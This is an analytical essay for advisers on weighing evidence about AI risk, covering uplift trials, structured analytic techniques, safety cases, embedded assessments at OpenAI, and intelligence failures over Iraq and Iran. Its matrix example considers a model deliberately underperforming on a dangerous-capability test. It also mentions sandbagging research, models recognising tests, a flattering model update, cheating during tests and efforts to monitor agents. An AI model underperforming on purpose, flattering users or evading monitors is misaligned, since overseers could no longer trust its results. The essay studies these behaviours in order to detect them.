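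This calculation treats the credible interval as if it came from the data alone, although the interval also reflects the model's starting assumptions. The centre is also slightly uncertain. If the adviser uses the reported 1.42 instead of the middle of the interval, the ratio of 1.1 becomes 1.03 in the other direction, favouring a doubling, and the case against a fourfold gain falls to just under 100 to 1. More importantly, a normal curve is a poor guide to real uncertainty more than three standard deviations from its centre. The count of nine successes gave only 15 to 1 on a related question. It is therefore safer for the adviser to report strong evidence against a fourfold gain than to give an exact number.

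Anyone who reports that the trial found "no effect" mistakes a failure to detect an effect for proof that there was none. If AI had truly doubled the success rate on the main outcome from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference less than half the time. The phrase also leaves out the steady advantage in the intermediate steps, which might matter to someone with more than eight weeks.

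The claim "AI gives novices a 40% uplift" is just as misleading. It presents the middle of a wide interval as the finding, although the interval includes both a loss of about a quarter and a gain of more than 160%. It also omits that the analysis was not planned in advance. Many listeners will take 40% to mean 40 percentage points, but a multiplier of 1.42 would raise a success rate of 5% only to about 7%. The estimate is also for a typical task. For the core tasks, the pooled model gave a lower multiplier of 1.32, with an interval that also included no effect.

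Both phrases have another fault when people apply them to a current model. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and later ones are considerably more capable. In a biology exercise reported by Anthropic and quoted by thezvi, graders estimated that participants' work with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. These estimates can't replace the trial because they don't come from a comparison with people who worked without the model, but they give some reason to doubt that the trial's result still holds.

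Even moderate doubt of this kind makes the trial much weaker evidence. An adviser might think there is a 50% chance that a new model is so different that the trial's result would be equally likely whether or not the model quadruples novices' success. The evidence against a fourfold gain from the new model then falls from more than 100 to 1 to about 2 to 1.

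## Methods for challenging a conclusion, and how well they work

An adviser who has already reached a conclusion is a poor judge of its faults. Intelligence agencies have long had the same problem. They teach structured analytic techniques, which require analysts to write down their assumptions, alternatives and evidence so that others can check them. American agencies began using many more of these techniques after they wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) reported in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, written for the think tank RAND, that the agencies had made little effort to learn whether the techniques improved analysis. Academics have tested several of them, and one of the agencies' favourites has performed rather badly.

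### Listing what has to be true

A key assumptions check takes the least time. An adviser can do one in five steps:

1. Write the conclusion in one sentence.
2. List everything that must be true for it to hold, including what seems too obvious to mention.
3. For each item, ask what supports it and when it would be false.
4. Mark each item as well supported, supported with a caveat, or unsupported.
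5. Investigate the unsupported items, or state them beside the conclusion.

Suppose a memo concludes that a model is safe to release because its filter blocks 95% of harmful requests. This conclusion holds only if attackers write requests like those in the test, nobody steals the model's weights, and the same filter applies to customers who buy access through a reseller. The safety team may have evidence for the first assumption but never have considered the third. Alarming memos also depend on assumptions, such as that someone with a written plan could carry it out, or that attackers would choose this model over one they already have.

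There is no good evidence that listing assumptions makes conclusions more accurate. Artner and colleagues found little or no evidence that any individual technique does. Making the list is still worth an hour, because a reader who sees it can object to an item on it. Its weakness is that people list the assumptions they are already aware of, so someone from outside the team should add to it.

### Four explanations for a low score

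Analysis of competing hypotheses is more elaborate. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed it to stop analysts from settling on the first plausible explanation and then collecting support for it. In outline, the analyst should:

1. List every plausible hypothesis, preferably with colleagues.
2. List the evidence, including anything that ought to be there but isn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top, and work along each row, asking how well that finding fits each hypothesis.
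4. Set aside rows that fit every hypothesis equally well, since they have no diagnosticity.
5. Judge each hypothesis by the evidence against it, not by the amount in its favour.
6. Check whether the answer depends on one or two rows that could be wrong.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, and what future finding would change their order.

Suppose a model scores 12% on a test of a dangerous skill, and its developer would restrict the model if it reached 50%. The developer concludes that the model lacks the skill. The adviser adds three rival explanations: the testers elicited the skill poorly, the test doesn't measure the skill, or the model underperformed on purpose. He then fills in a matrix with everything else he knows.

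| Finding | Model lacks the ability | Elicitation was poor | Test is invalid | Model underperformed on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model scored 12% | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Specialists scored 65% on the test and novices 10% | Fits | Fits | Fits badly | Fits |
| Another team spent two weeks on better prompts and tools, and the model scored 14% | Fits | Fits badly | Fits | Fits |
| The model scored 90% on a written exam in the subject | Fits less well | Fits | Fits | Fits |
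| It got the easiest questions right and the hardest wrong | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits less well |

The developer's memo leads with the 12% score, but that score fits all four explanations, so it doesn't help to choose between them. The specialists' scores are evidence against an invalid test, though a test can suit people and still be wrong for a model, for instance if the model can't read the diagrams. The second team's failure is evidence against poor elicitation. The remaining explanations are inability and deliberate underperformance, and there is one piece of weak evidence against each.

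The explanations tie in Heuer's matrix because it has no place for how likely each one was to begin with. The adviser has to supply those probabilities. If he thinks models usually fail tests because they can't do them, he might put inability at 70% and each of the others at 10%. He can then ask which further finding would change those numbers most. The percentages below are his guesses at how likely each result would be under each explanation.

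| Possible next finding | Model lacks the ability | Elicitation was poor | Test is invalid | Model underperformed on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another low score on the same test | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| A high score on a practical test of the same skill | 5% | 20% | 70% | 20% |
| A much higher score on new questions after brief training on a few correct answers | 5% | 70% | 10% | 70% |

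Repeating the test would provide no new information. A practical test is the best way to find out whether the original test was at fault, and brief training is the best way to distinguish a model that lacks the ability from one that has it but didn't use it. If the score jumps after training, the probability that the model lacked the ability falls from 70% to 19% (0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, and 0.035 / 0.185 ≈ 0.19), and the probability that it had the ability all along rises from 20% to 76%. If the score stays low, the probability that the model lacks the ability rises to 82%.

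Some evidence supports the training check. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute and elsewhere built models that underperformed on purpose. Training on a single correct demonstration consistently recovered the missing performance, but it sometimes also raised the scores of models that had not been underperforming on purpose. A higher score after training is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of concealment.

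A jump also wouldn't show whether the earlier result came from poor elicitation or deliberate underperformance. The model has the skill in both cases, so the difference hardly matters for the release decision, but it matters a great deal for the developer's other tests, because a model that held back once may have done so elsewhere. To tell the two apart, the adviser would need other evidence, such as records of the model's reasoning during the test or its performance on similar work in ordinary use.

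### What happened when analysts used the matrix

In one of the few experiments with working analysts, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 analysts to work on a problem with or without analysis of competing hypotheses. The researchers could calculate the right probabilities for the problem. The analysts trained in the method skipped some of its steps. The researchers found mixed evidence that the method reduced confirmation bias, the habit of seeking and interpreting information to support what one already thinks. They also saw signs that it could make judgements less consistent and less accurate. In a related paper, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) reported that analysts who used the method were better at telling which information was useful, but those who did not use it judged the probabilities slightly more accurately.

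Whitesmith (2019) tested the version of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses that the British government taught. It made no difference to the share of participants who showed confirmation bias, or to the share who gave information too much weight because of when they received it.

The older studies that Artner and colleagues collected are no more encouraging. In a 2004 experiment by the Mitre Corporation, the method reduced confirmation bias only among people with no professional background in intelligence. A study published in 2000 tried structured hypothesis testing on analysts at military intelligence centres. Accuracy improved markedly in one experiment but hardly changed in the other.

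These studies are small. An experiment with about 25 analysts in each group, like the one by Dhami and colleagues, would usually detect only a large effect, so the technique may still have a modest benefit. But since it takes hours and has spread across several governments, there should be clearer evidence by now.

The matrix might fail because the marks can reflect the bias of the person filling it in. An adviser who wants the model released can decide that the 90% exam score is consistent with the model lacking the ability, since many people pass exams in subjects they can't practise. He could give a colleague a blank copy and discuss only the cells where their marks differ. That would at least show where they disagree, though this variant has no tested record either.

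### Asking about the opposite result

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) got better results by having students ask themselves a single question. They repeated the death penalty experiment, in which supporters and opponents read one study for each side, but varied the instructions. One group got nothing extra. They told a second group to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror. A third group had to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have rated the study the same way if its results had supported the other side.

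Students told to be fair favoured the study that supported their view about as much as students given no extra instructions. Students told to imagine the opposite result showed no significant bias, and the two sides no longer reported that their views had moved further apart. In a parallel experiment on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, considering the opposite again reduced bias more than an appeal to fairness did.

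To check whether a study's result is affecting how much he trusts it, an adviser can first describe how the testers ran the study without mentioning what they found. He then decides how much he would trust it if it had found the reverse. If that differs from how much he trusts it now, he writes down why. For example, GAO's chatbot test consisted of only four attempts, all of them successful. A company lawyer who dismisses the test as too small should ask whether she would have advertised four refusals, and a campaigner who thinks it settles the matter should ask whether four refusals would have reassured him.

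The answers needn't match, because prior knowledge can justify examining one result more closely. But he has to give his reasons to answer the question, and a colleague can then judge whether those reasons predate the result.

The broader form of the method is to assume that the conclusion is wrong and think of reasons. It works best when people are asked for only a few. In 2002 Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker asked people to list either two or ten ways a known outcome could have turned out differently. Those who had to find ten became more convinced that the outcome had been inevitable, apparently because they took the difficulty of finding them as a sign that there were few alternatives. An adviser should therefore ask a minister for two or three ways the decision could go wrong.

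Lord, Lepper and Preston's participants were students with nothing at stake, and an experimenter had just reminded them what to do. A chief executive with a launch date may forget to ask the question, or may answer it dishonestly. Considering the opposite still has better experimental support than the matrix, and it takes about a minute.

### Appointed critics and real ones

In devil's advocacy, a group first writes down its preferred plan and the reasons for it. It then appoints someone to build the most persuasive case against the plan, answers that case, and keeps, changes or drops the plan. In dialectical inquiry, the critic also has to propose a rival plan based on opposite assumptions.

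Schwenk (1990) combined the laboratory experiments on devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry. The experiments usually compared these methods with what he called the expert approach, in which people receive one recommendation and its assumptions with no criticism. Devil's advocacy led to better decisions than the expert approach, but the advantage of dialectical inquiry was less certain. An adviser could conclude that a critic who only attacks the recommendation is enough, and that making the critic design an alternative adds work for little gain.

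Nemeth and colleagues (2001) exposed groups to either a sincere dissenter, who really disagreed with them, or one of three kinds of devil's advocate. The three kinds differed in whether the group knew the advocate's own view and whether that view matched the role. The sincere dissenter stimulated more and better thinking than any of the devil's advocates. In another paper that year, Nemeth's team found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. Artner and colleagues report that some academic studies similarly found that devil's advocacy increased confidence in the favoured hypothesis.

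These findings are compatible, because Schwenk's experiments compared an appointed critic with no critic, while Nemeth's compared an appointed critic with a real opponent. Group members know that an appointed critic is playing a part, and they can feel they have done their duty by listening. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey similarly found in 2002 that real disagreement did more than an appointed critic to stop group members from asking mainly for articles that supported their choice.

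A chair should find out whether anyone already disagrees before appointing a devil's advocate. Before OpenAI launched its flattering GPT-4o update, some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. A colleague appointed to argue against the launch might have raised server costs or bad timing and never mentioned the model's tone. If nobody disagrees, an appointed critic is still better than none.

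### Rival teams and the 1976 exercise

An organisation can also give two teams the same evidence and have them work separately, with each writing down what finding would change its mind. The teams then exchange drafts and reply to each other, and someone from neither team writes up their remaining disagreements. Few controlled experiments have tested this method on anything like an intelligence estimate, and the best-known real case is a cautionary example.

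In 1976, critics of the CIA thought its annual estimates of Soviet nuclear forces were too relaxed. They had some reason, since the agency had earlier underestimated how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. The president's outside advisers on intelligence pressed for a competing analysis, and the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, approved one. Three outside panels, together called Team B, received the same classified material as the agency's analysts. Two panels assessed missile accuracy and air defence, and the third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, assessed Soviet strategic aims.

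The organisers chose the members of Pipes's panel because they already held a darker view of the Soviet threat than the CIA did, as the panel's report acknowledged. The panel accused the CIA of mirror imaging, which Artner and colleagues define as assuming that foreign leaders would behave much as one's own would. This was a fair criticism of the CIA's method, but the panel made errors of its own, mostly in one direction. For example, it expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when the actual number was about 235.

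The panel handled missing evidence worse. It found no sign that the Soviet Union had deployed a way of detecting submarines without using sound. It considered this hard to explain, given how much research the Soviets had done, and suggested that they might have already deployed such a system. Finding one would also have alarmed the panel, so neither result could have reassured it.

Senators who reviewed the exercise two years later objected that the choice of members had largely decided the outcome. A panel made up only of people who thought the CIA alarmist would have had the same fault. An AI company that picks three friendly professors to review its safety report can predict most of what they will say, and so can a minister who picks three campaigners. An organiser who wants to learn something should choose challengers from both sides, or at least some whose views she doesn't know.

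### Corrections that go too far

Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) see Team B's kind of error as a general risk. They argue that structured techniques treat biases as if they ran in only one direction. A technique against overconfidence may produce underconfidence, and people who measure only overconfidence won't notice. Suppose an adviser says he is 90% sure of a series of claims, 80% of which turn out to be true. After a course in challenging his conclusions, he says he is 60% sure of similar claims. He is no longer overconfident, but his error has grown from 10 points to 20.

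Chang and colleagues also question breaking a problem into many small judgements. The low-score matrix has five rows and four columns, so it needs 20 judgements, and each adds some random error. If an adviser multiplies five likelihood ratios and is typically wrong about each by a factor of 1.5, with independent errors, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.5 (the exponential of 0.405 × √5). A single overall judgement that was typically wrong by a factor of two would be more accurate. Whether breaking a problem down helps therefore depends on how good the small judgements are, and they complain that nobody had tested this for intelligence work.

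Defenders of structured techniques reply that the techniques have purposes besides accuracy. A reader who can see an analyst's assumptions and evidence can replace one with his own and see what changes. Two experiments by Philip Tetlock found that developing scenarios, which describe several possible futures, made people's predictions worse. Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson answered that agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for a range of outcomes, not to predict one. A review by Artner and colleagues gives this argument some support. In its small sample of intelligence publications, the minority that used structured techniques covered a wider range of outcomes and implications than the rest. But the analysts who chose the techniques may simply have been more thorough, and the review didn't measure accuracy.

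Transparency is a good reason to show a minister the low-score matrix, even if the matrix didn't improve the adviser's judgement. The minister could object to a mark or ask why nobody has tried further training. But the techniques don't guarantee transparency. RAND's reviewers couldn't always follow the logic behind them in the finished papers, and the analysts in the experiment by Dhami and colleagues skipped steps, so a published matrix may not reflect how its author reached his answer. If transparency is the aim, somebody should test whether readers find more mistakes in a matrix than in two pages of good prose.

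### Searching a safety case for defeaters

Some AI developers justify releasing a model with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. Poor elicitation, an invalid test and deliberate underperformance are all defeaters for a safety case that relies on a low score.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) work through an argument that releasing a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because the model can't do serious harm in cyberspace. For this to hold, the model must not give attackers meaningful help with conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and must pose no risk of new kinds of attack. The developer supports each of these claims with further claims and ultimately with test results. Challengers then examine each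 part of the argument to show where it could fail.

People who challenge a conclusion will usually find more doubts than a company has time to investigate. Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking the doubts by how far each would lower confidence in the main claim, whether it would break the argument's logic, how likely it is to be right, and how much work it would take to resolve. The developer can then change the system or the argument, for instance by replacing "no risk of new kinds of attack" with a weaker claim that it can support.

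The arithmetic is sobering. Barrett and colleagues took a fragment of the argument with only seven components, all of which had to be true. If the components are independent, confidence in the whole is the product of the confidence in each. To be 95% sure of the fragment, a developer would have to be about 99.3% sure of every component, since

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95.

A decision-maker who is 95% sure of each of seven independent claims in a safety case can be only about 70% sure that all seven are true. A full safety case has many more than seven parts, and decision-makers can rarely be 99% sure of a claim about what attackers will do next year.

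A developer can support a claim better with several arguments than with one. Two independent arguments that are each 80% reliable would both fail only 4% of the time. This calculation doesn't apply to two arguments based on tests that the model could recognise, because they aren't independent.

To estimate the probabilities, Barrett and colleagues propose a version of the Delphi method that uses AI models instead of human experts. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates, see one another's answers and revise their own. Barrett and colleagues say the models' results would be easier to reproduce than human opinions. That is probably true, but a reproducible estimate can still be wrong, and AI agents have interpreted data to suit their prior beliefs. Barrett and colleagues value the process more than the final number, because trying to produce a number exposes weak parts of the argument.

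The search for objections is also one-sided. A safety case claims that a system is safe, so every successful challenge makes the reader more worried. A minister considering a ban should have the case for the ban challenged too, for example by having challengers look for reasons why it wouldn't reduce the risk. A long table of objections and answers can impress a board even if the answers are poor. To reduce that danger, Barrett and colleagues recommend that some challengers come from outside the company.

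### Assessors inside the company

Outsiders can challenge only what they can see, and until 2026 they mostly tested models remotely. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares this with inspections of banks, nuclear plants and food factories. The paper comes mainly from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

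In the first such assessment, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. This is decent evidence that an outsider can find things insiders miss, though no Anthropic employee did the same three-week test with similar effort for comparison. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in later worked at OpenAI for six days, but they couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

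In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company named its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which studies whether models scheme against their developers) and Goodfire (which analyses models' internal workings). OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

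Two of the four published their terms in some detail. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a search for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. The table compares these terms with the recommendations in GovAI's September paper.

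| | What Charnock and colleagues recommend | What OpenAI agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The same as employees who do similar work; the company gives reasons for any refusal | Selected models and records; Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides |
| Conversations with staff | Interviews, meetings and message channels, as needed | Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest others |
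| Length | Continuous | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Public reports | Detailed, at least every quarter | One from Transluce, two from Apollo |
| Redaction | A narrow right to remove sensitive information | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Unresolved disputes | A senior employee, then the board, and eventually a government body | For Transluce, OpenAI's executives and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

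Transluce stated that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks conversations with employees matter because they show outsiders what they have overlooked. This seems right, since assessors who can look only where they have asked to look will have trouble finding a problem that nobody has told them about. This limit is the terms' greatest weakness as a method of challenge.

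In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Thezvi welcomed the four choices but pointed out that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR will also study only misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, although it had proposed a broad survey in October. Mother Jones complained that a truly independent investigation wouldn't leave so many decisions to the company under investigation.

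OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety employees, who said afterwards that the company was retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, called the promise an "awkward overpromise". He had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. The three have a grievance, but they know better than most outsiders what an employee can see. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information improperly while working with outside safety researchers. Thezvi worries that other employees will now be reluctant to talk to assessors.

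OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. The company has secrets to protect, and Charnock and colleagues accept that assessors on site may come across valuable information by accident. They suggest vetting and supervising assessors and limiting what they take away, which would protect the company without restricting what assessors can examine.

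The rules on publication are better than the rules on access. In June, METR still needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post about GPT-5.6 Sol. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI has now agreed not to withhold data from Apollo merely because it might look bad. OpenAI can't demand redactions for that reason either. Apollo may also explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

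One of Apollo's conditions is harder to judge, which is that Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This is a reasonable way to keep office rumours out of a public report, but it also lets OpenAI block a true statement that is based only on what people remember. Apollo can say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Readers should take such a notice seriously without assuming that OpenAI is hiding something true, since a company would also refuse to confirm a false rumour.

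The ban on publishing results about internal-only models has larger consequences for a minister. Suppose Transluce finds that OpenAI's deception tests work well on released models but badly on a newer one that only employees use. Transluce's public report could discuss only the released models. OpenAI's board committee would get the unredacted findings, so the people who decide on a release could act on them, but officials outside the company would see only the more reassuring results.

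Assessors can also have reasons to favor one finding over another. OpenAI approves the individual employees whom Transluce sends; the stated purpose is to screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, but it hopes for broader access in early 2027, so it has some reason to avoid displeasing OpenAI. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which thezvi thinks makes its role look like contract work. By contrast, Apollo has built its reputation on the danger of scheming models, and a report that found no scheming would attract less attention. An adviser who receives one of these reports should ask whether the assessor would have published the opposite finding, and whether OpenAI would have allowed it.

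## Stating uncertainty so that it reaches the decision

An adviser's caveats can disappear when somebody shortens his paper, even if he weighed a report carefully and answered every challenge to his conclusion. The best-documented example is from 2002, when American and British officials turned secret assessments of Iraq's weapons into papers for the public. Later inquiries released much of the secret text, so anyone can compare it with the public versions.

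### Two versions of the same intelligence

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq. These estimates are the agencies' most authoritative joint judgements. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The same month, they published an unclassified version, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*.

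The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two documents in 2004. Most of the examples below come from its report, as described in the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. The last example is about aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy.

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical stocks | "Little specific information", but probably at least 100 tonnes and possibly 500 | Probably a few hundred tonnes |
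| Chemical production | "We assess" that Iraq has resumed it | Iraq has resumed it |
| Biological attack | Iraq could use bombs, missiles, sprayers or covert operatives | The same, "potentially against the U.S. homeland" |
| Drones | Air Force intelligence disagrees that Iraq probably intends them for biological weapons | No mention of the disagreement |
| Aluminium tubes | The Energy and State Departments disagree that they are for nuclear work, and give reasons | "Some" specialists disagree |

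Officials told the committee's staff that they had cut phrases such as "we assess" for stylistic reasons, because the paper would represent the whole government. That may be true, but the cut still made judgements read as facts. Nobody could explain who had added the words about the US homeland. The new figure for chemical stocks was within the old range, so it wasn't an exaggeration, but readers no longer learned how little information supported it.

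A dissent is harder to weigh when a summary leaves out who holds it and why, as happened with the tubes. The Energy Department agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme but thought the tubes probably weren't part of it. The State Department's analysts also doubted the link, citing the very large quantities, the way Iraq had tested the tubes and how little it had done to hide the purchases, according to excerpts published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Members of the public who read that "some" specialists disagreed couldn't know that the dissenters included the department that runs America's nuclear weapons laboratories.

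Officials began drafting the public paper in May 2002 as a separate document and later merged it with declassified parts of the estimate. The National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, sees a draft from July as a sign that the public case for war came before the analysis. The date fits that reading, but officials could also have reused the draft because they were short of time.

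In March 2002, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, described its information on Iraq's weapons as "sporadic and patchy". In August it admitted knowing little about Iraq's chemical and biological work since late 1998. The government left these warnings out of the public dossier it published that September. In the dossier, it said that secret intelligence added significantly to the public evidence, and that it could give only limited detail because it had to protect its sources. Tony Blair, the prime minister, told Parliament that the intelligence picture was "extensive, detailed and authoritative".

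Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, led an official review in 2004. His panel thought the dossier might have made readers believe that the intelligence behind it was fuller and firmer than it was, and called the missing warnings a serious weakness. But the panel also found that the dossier's judgements went to the outer limits of the intelligence, not beyond them. The news report *Butler* records that he found no "deliberate distortion".

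The secret assessments had a related fault. Their warnings were in the body of each paper, not in the key judgements at the front. Experienced readers would have found them, but anyone who copied out only the key judgements would have omitted them. According to *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, part of a later British inquiry, the committee's former chairman, Sir John Scarlett, testified that since Butler's review the front page had carried a box on the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence. An AI company could easily do the same by putting the sample size and the main weakness of its tests on the same page as its conclusion.

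### Analysts' errors and leaders' selections

The American estimate would still have been wrong with every caveat restored. Investigators found no stockpiles of biological weapons, no substantial stocks of chemical ones, and no sign that Iraq had tried to restart its nuclear weapons programme after 1991. *Case Study* (2005), by a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, explains how the analysts went wrong.

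They had started from a reasonable hypothesis. Iraq had used chemical weapons before and had hidden programmes from inspectors, so it was probably doing so again. Over time they came to presume this was true, and some analysts treated evidence against it as a sign of deception. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, they called this a cover story, although the tubes had the same dimensions and material as rocket tubes that Iraq had declared in 1996. Nearly all the information on mobile biological laboratories came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

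The commission blamed the analysts more for failing to tell policymakers how little evidence they had than for lacking it. It also criticised the format of the president's daily brief, whose short articles and headlines left little or no room to express doubt. Several reports on one topic could seem to confirm each other even when they all came from one source. A minister who reads five news alerts about a single AI evaluation could easily make the same mistake.

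Political leaders then made their own selections from the intelligence. In 2008 the Senate committee compared major speeches by President Bush and his colleagues with the intelligence available when they gave them. Crail reports in *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* that the committee found support for many general statements about Iraq's weapons, though speakers sometimes sounded more certain than the analysts had been. Other claims had no support, such as one that Iraq had underground weapons facilities that ordinary airstrikes couldn't destroy. The intelligence contradicted suggestions that Saddam Hussein was prepared to give Iraq's weapons to terrorists for attacks on the United States.

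When he presented the findings in *Prewar Iraq Intelligence* (2008), the committee's Democratic chairman, Jay Rockefeller, also objected that the administration could declassify whatever supported its policy, while anyone who disclosed the rest risked prosecution. AI companies have a milder form of this advantage, since they can publish a reassuring result and keep an awkward one confidential.

The committee approved the report by ten votes to five. Several Republican members complained that the majority had refused to examine similar statements by the Clinton administration, and that the officials whose statements it examined had no chance to respond. These complaints about how the committee chose its cases are fair, but they don't show that it misread the speeches it examined.

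The inquiries also gave seemingly conflicting accounts of pressure on analysts, which can both be right because they concern different subjects. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had influenced the weapons assessments, whereas Rockefeller said officials had pressed analysts to support a link between Iraq and the September 11 attackers. The commission's mandate also didn't cover how policymakers had used the intelligence.

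The remedy depends on the problem. Better wording would have helped with the missing caveats, but Curveball's stories needed better checking. A leader who wants to leave something out can ignore even a well-written summary, though precise wording in the original makes the omission easier to prove later.

### The sentence that opened the Iran estimate

A summary can mislead readers even when nobody removes anything. In December 2007 the US government published the key judgements of an estimate on Iran's nuclear programme. In the opening sentence, the agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003, and they added in the second half that Iran was at least keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons.

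A footnote defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and secret work on uranium, and excluded Iran's declared enrichment. Enrichment can produce the material for a bomb, which is usually harder to obtain than a design, and Iran was still openly enriching uranium. But news reports led with the halt, and many people concluded that the danger had passed. Two months later the director of national intelligence, Mike McConnell, told senators that he would have presented the judgement differently, and that weapon design was probably the least significant part of the programme.

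The opening sentence seems to have been largely right. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency also concluded that Iran's coordinated weapons effort took place before the end of 2003. The agencies erred by opening with a judgement that readers could easily misunderstand without its footnote. The misunderstanding reassured readers, whereas the lost caveats on Iraq had made the threat there look more certain.

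An adviser can test an opening sentence by imagining that the minister reads nothing else. If she would decide differently after reading the next page, the sentence needs rewriting. "The model did not reach the company's threshold" fails this test if the next page explains that the testers couldn't get the model to stop cheating.

### Set words and their ranges

The Iran estimate came with a note on its vocabulary, which Foreknowledge (2012) reproduces. In that note, "probably", "likely", "very likely" and "almost certainly" all indicated a greater than even chance, which could mean anything from 51% to 99%.

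Congress responded to the Iraq estimate and the September 11 attacks with a 2004 law that requires reviewers to check whether intelligence papers express uncertainty properly. According to the National Intelligence University, a directive on analytic standards followed in 2007. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) has since amended the version signed in 2015, *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The directive assigns a range of probabilities to each term for likelihood. *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) describes Britain's own scale, the probability yardstick. It comes from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for British analysts.

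| American terms | Range | British terms | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
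| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The American and British scales don't quite match. An American analyst who thinks an event has a 42% chance should call it unlikely, while a British analyst with the same estimate should call it a realistic possibility, which sounds more alarming. The British scale also has gaps, so an analyst whose estimate is 52% has to adjust it up or down to fit.

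Both scales are crude for rare disasters. In the earlier example of two officials and a three-month delay, one would delay a model's release if the chance of a serious attack was above 0.8%, and the other if it was above 6%. In Britain, "remote chance" covers one in a million as well as one in twenty-five (4%). The first official would release the model at one in a million and delay it at one in twenty-five, so she needs a number as well as the phrase.

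Besides setting vocabulary, the American directive requires analysts to put the main message first, separate information from assumptions, consider alternative explanations, and explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones. They should also tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies. PHIA expects British analysts to include contradictory information when it significantly affects a judgement. The public papers of 2002 would have needed substantial rewriting to meet either standard.

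A practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief called the American scale restrictive and cumbersome, and thought analysts were unlikely to use it, by which he meant less than 30% of the time. He noted that much of the best work reaches officials in a quick email or phone call. He had also sat through debates about whether something was "likely" or "very likely" when the reader only needed to know that it was likely. His complaint is reasonable for routine messages, but less convincing when the decision depends on the difference between the two terms.

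### Likelihood and analytic confidence

Likelihood is the stated probability that something is true or will happen. Analytic confidence describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind that probability are. British analysts use PHIA's scale to rate confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the information they have, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex or changeable the subject is.

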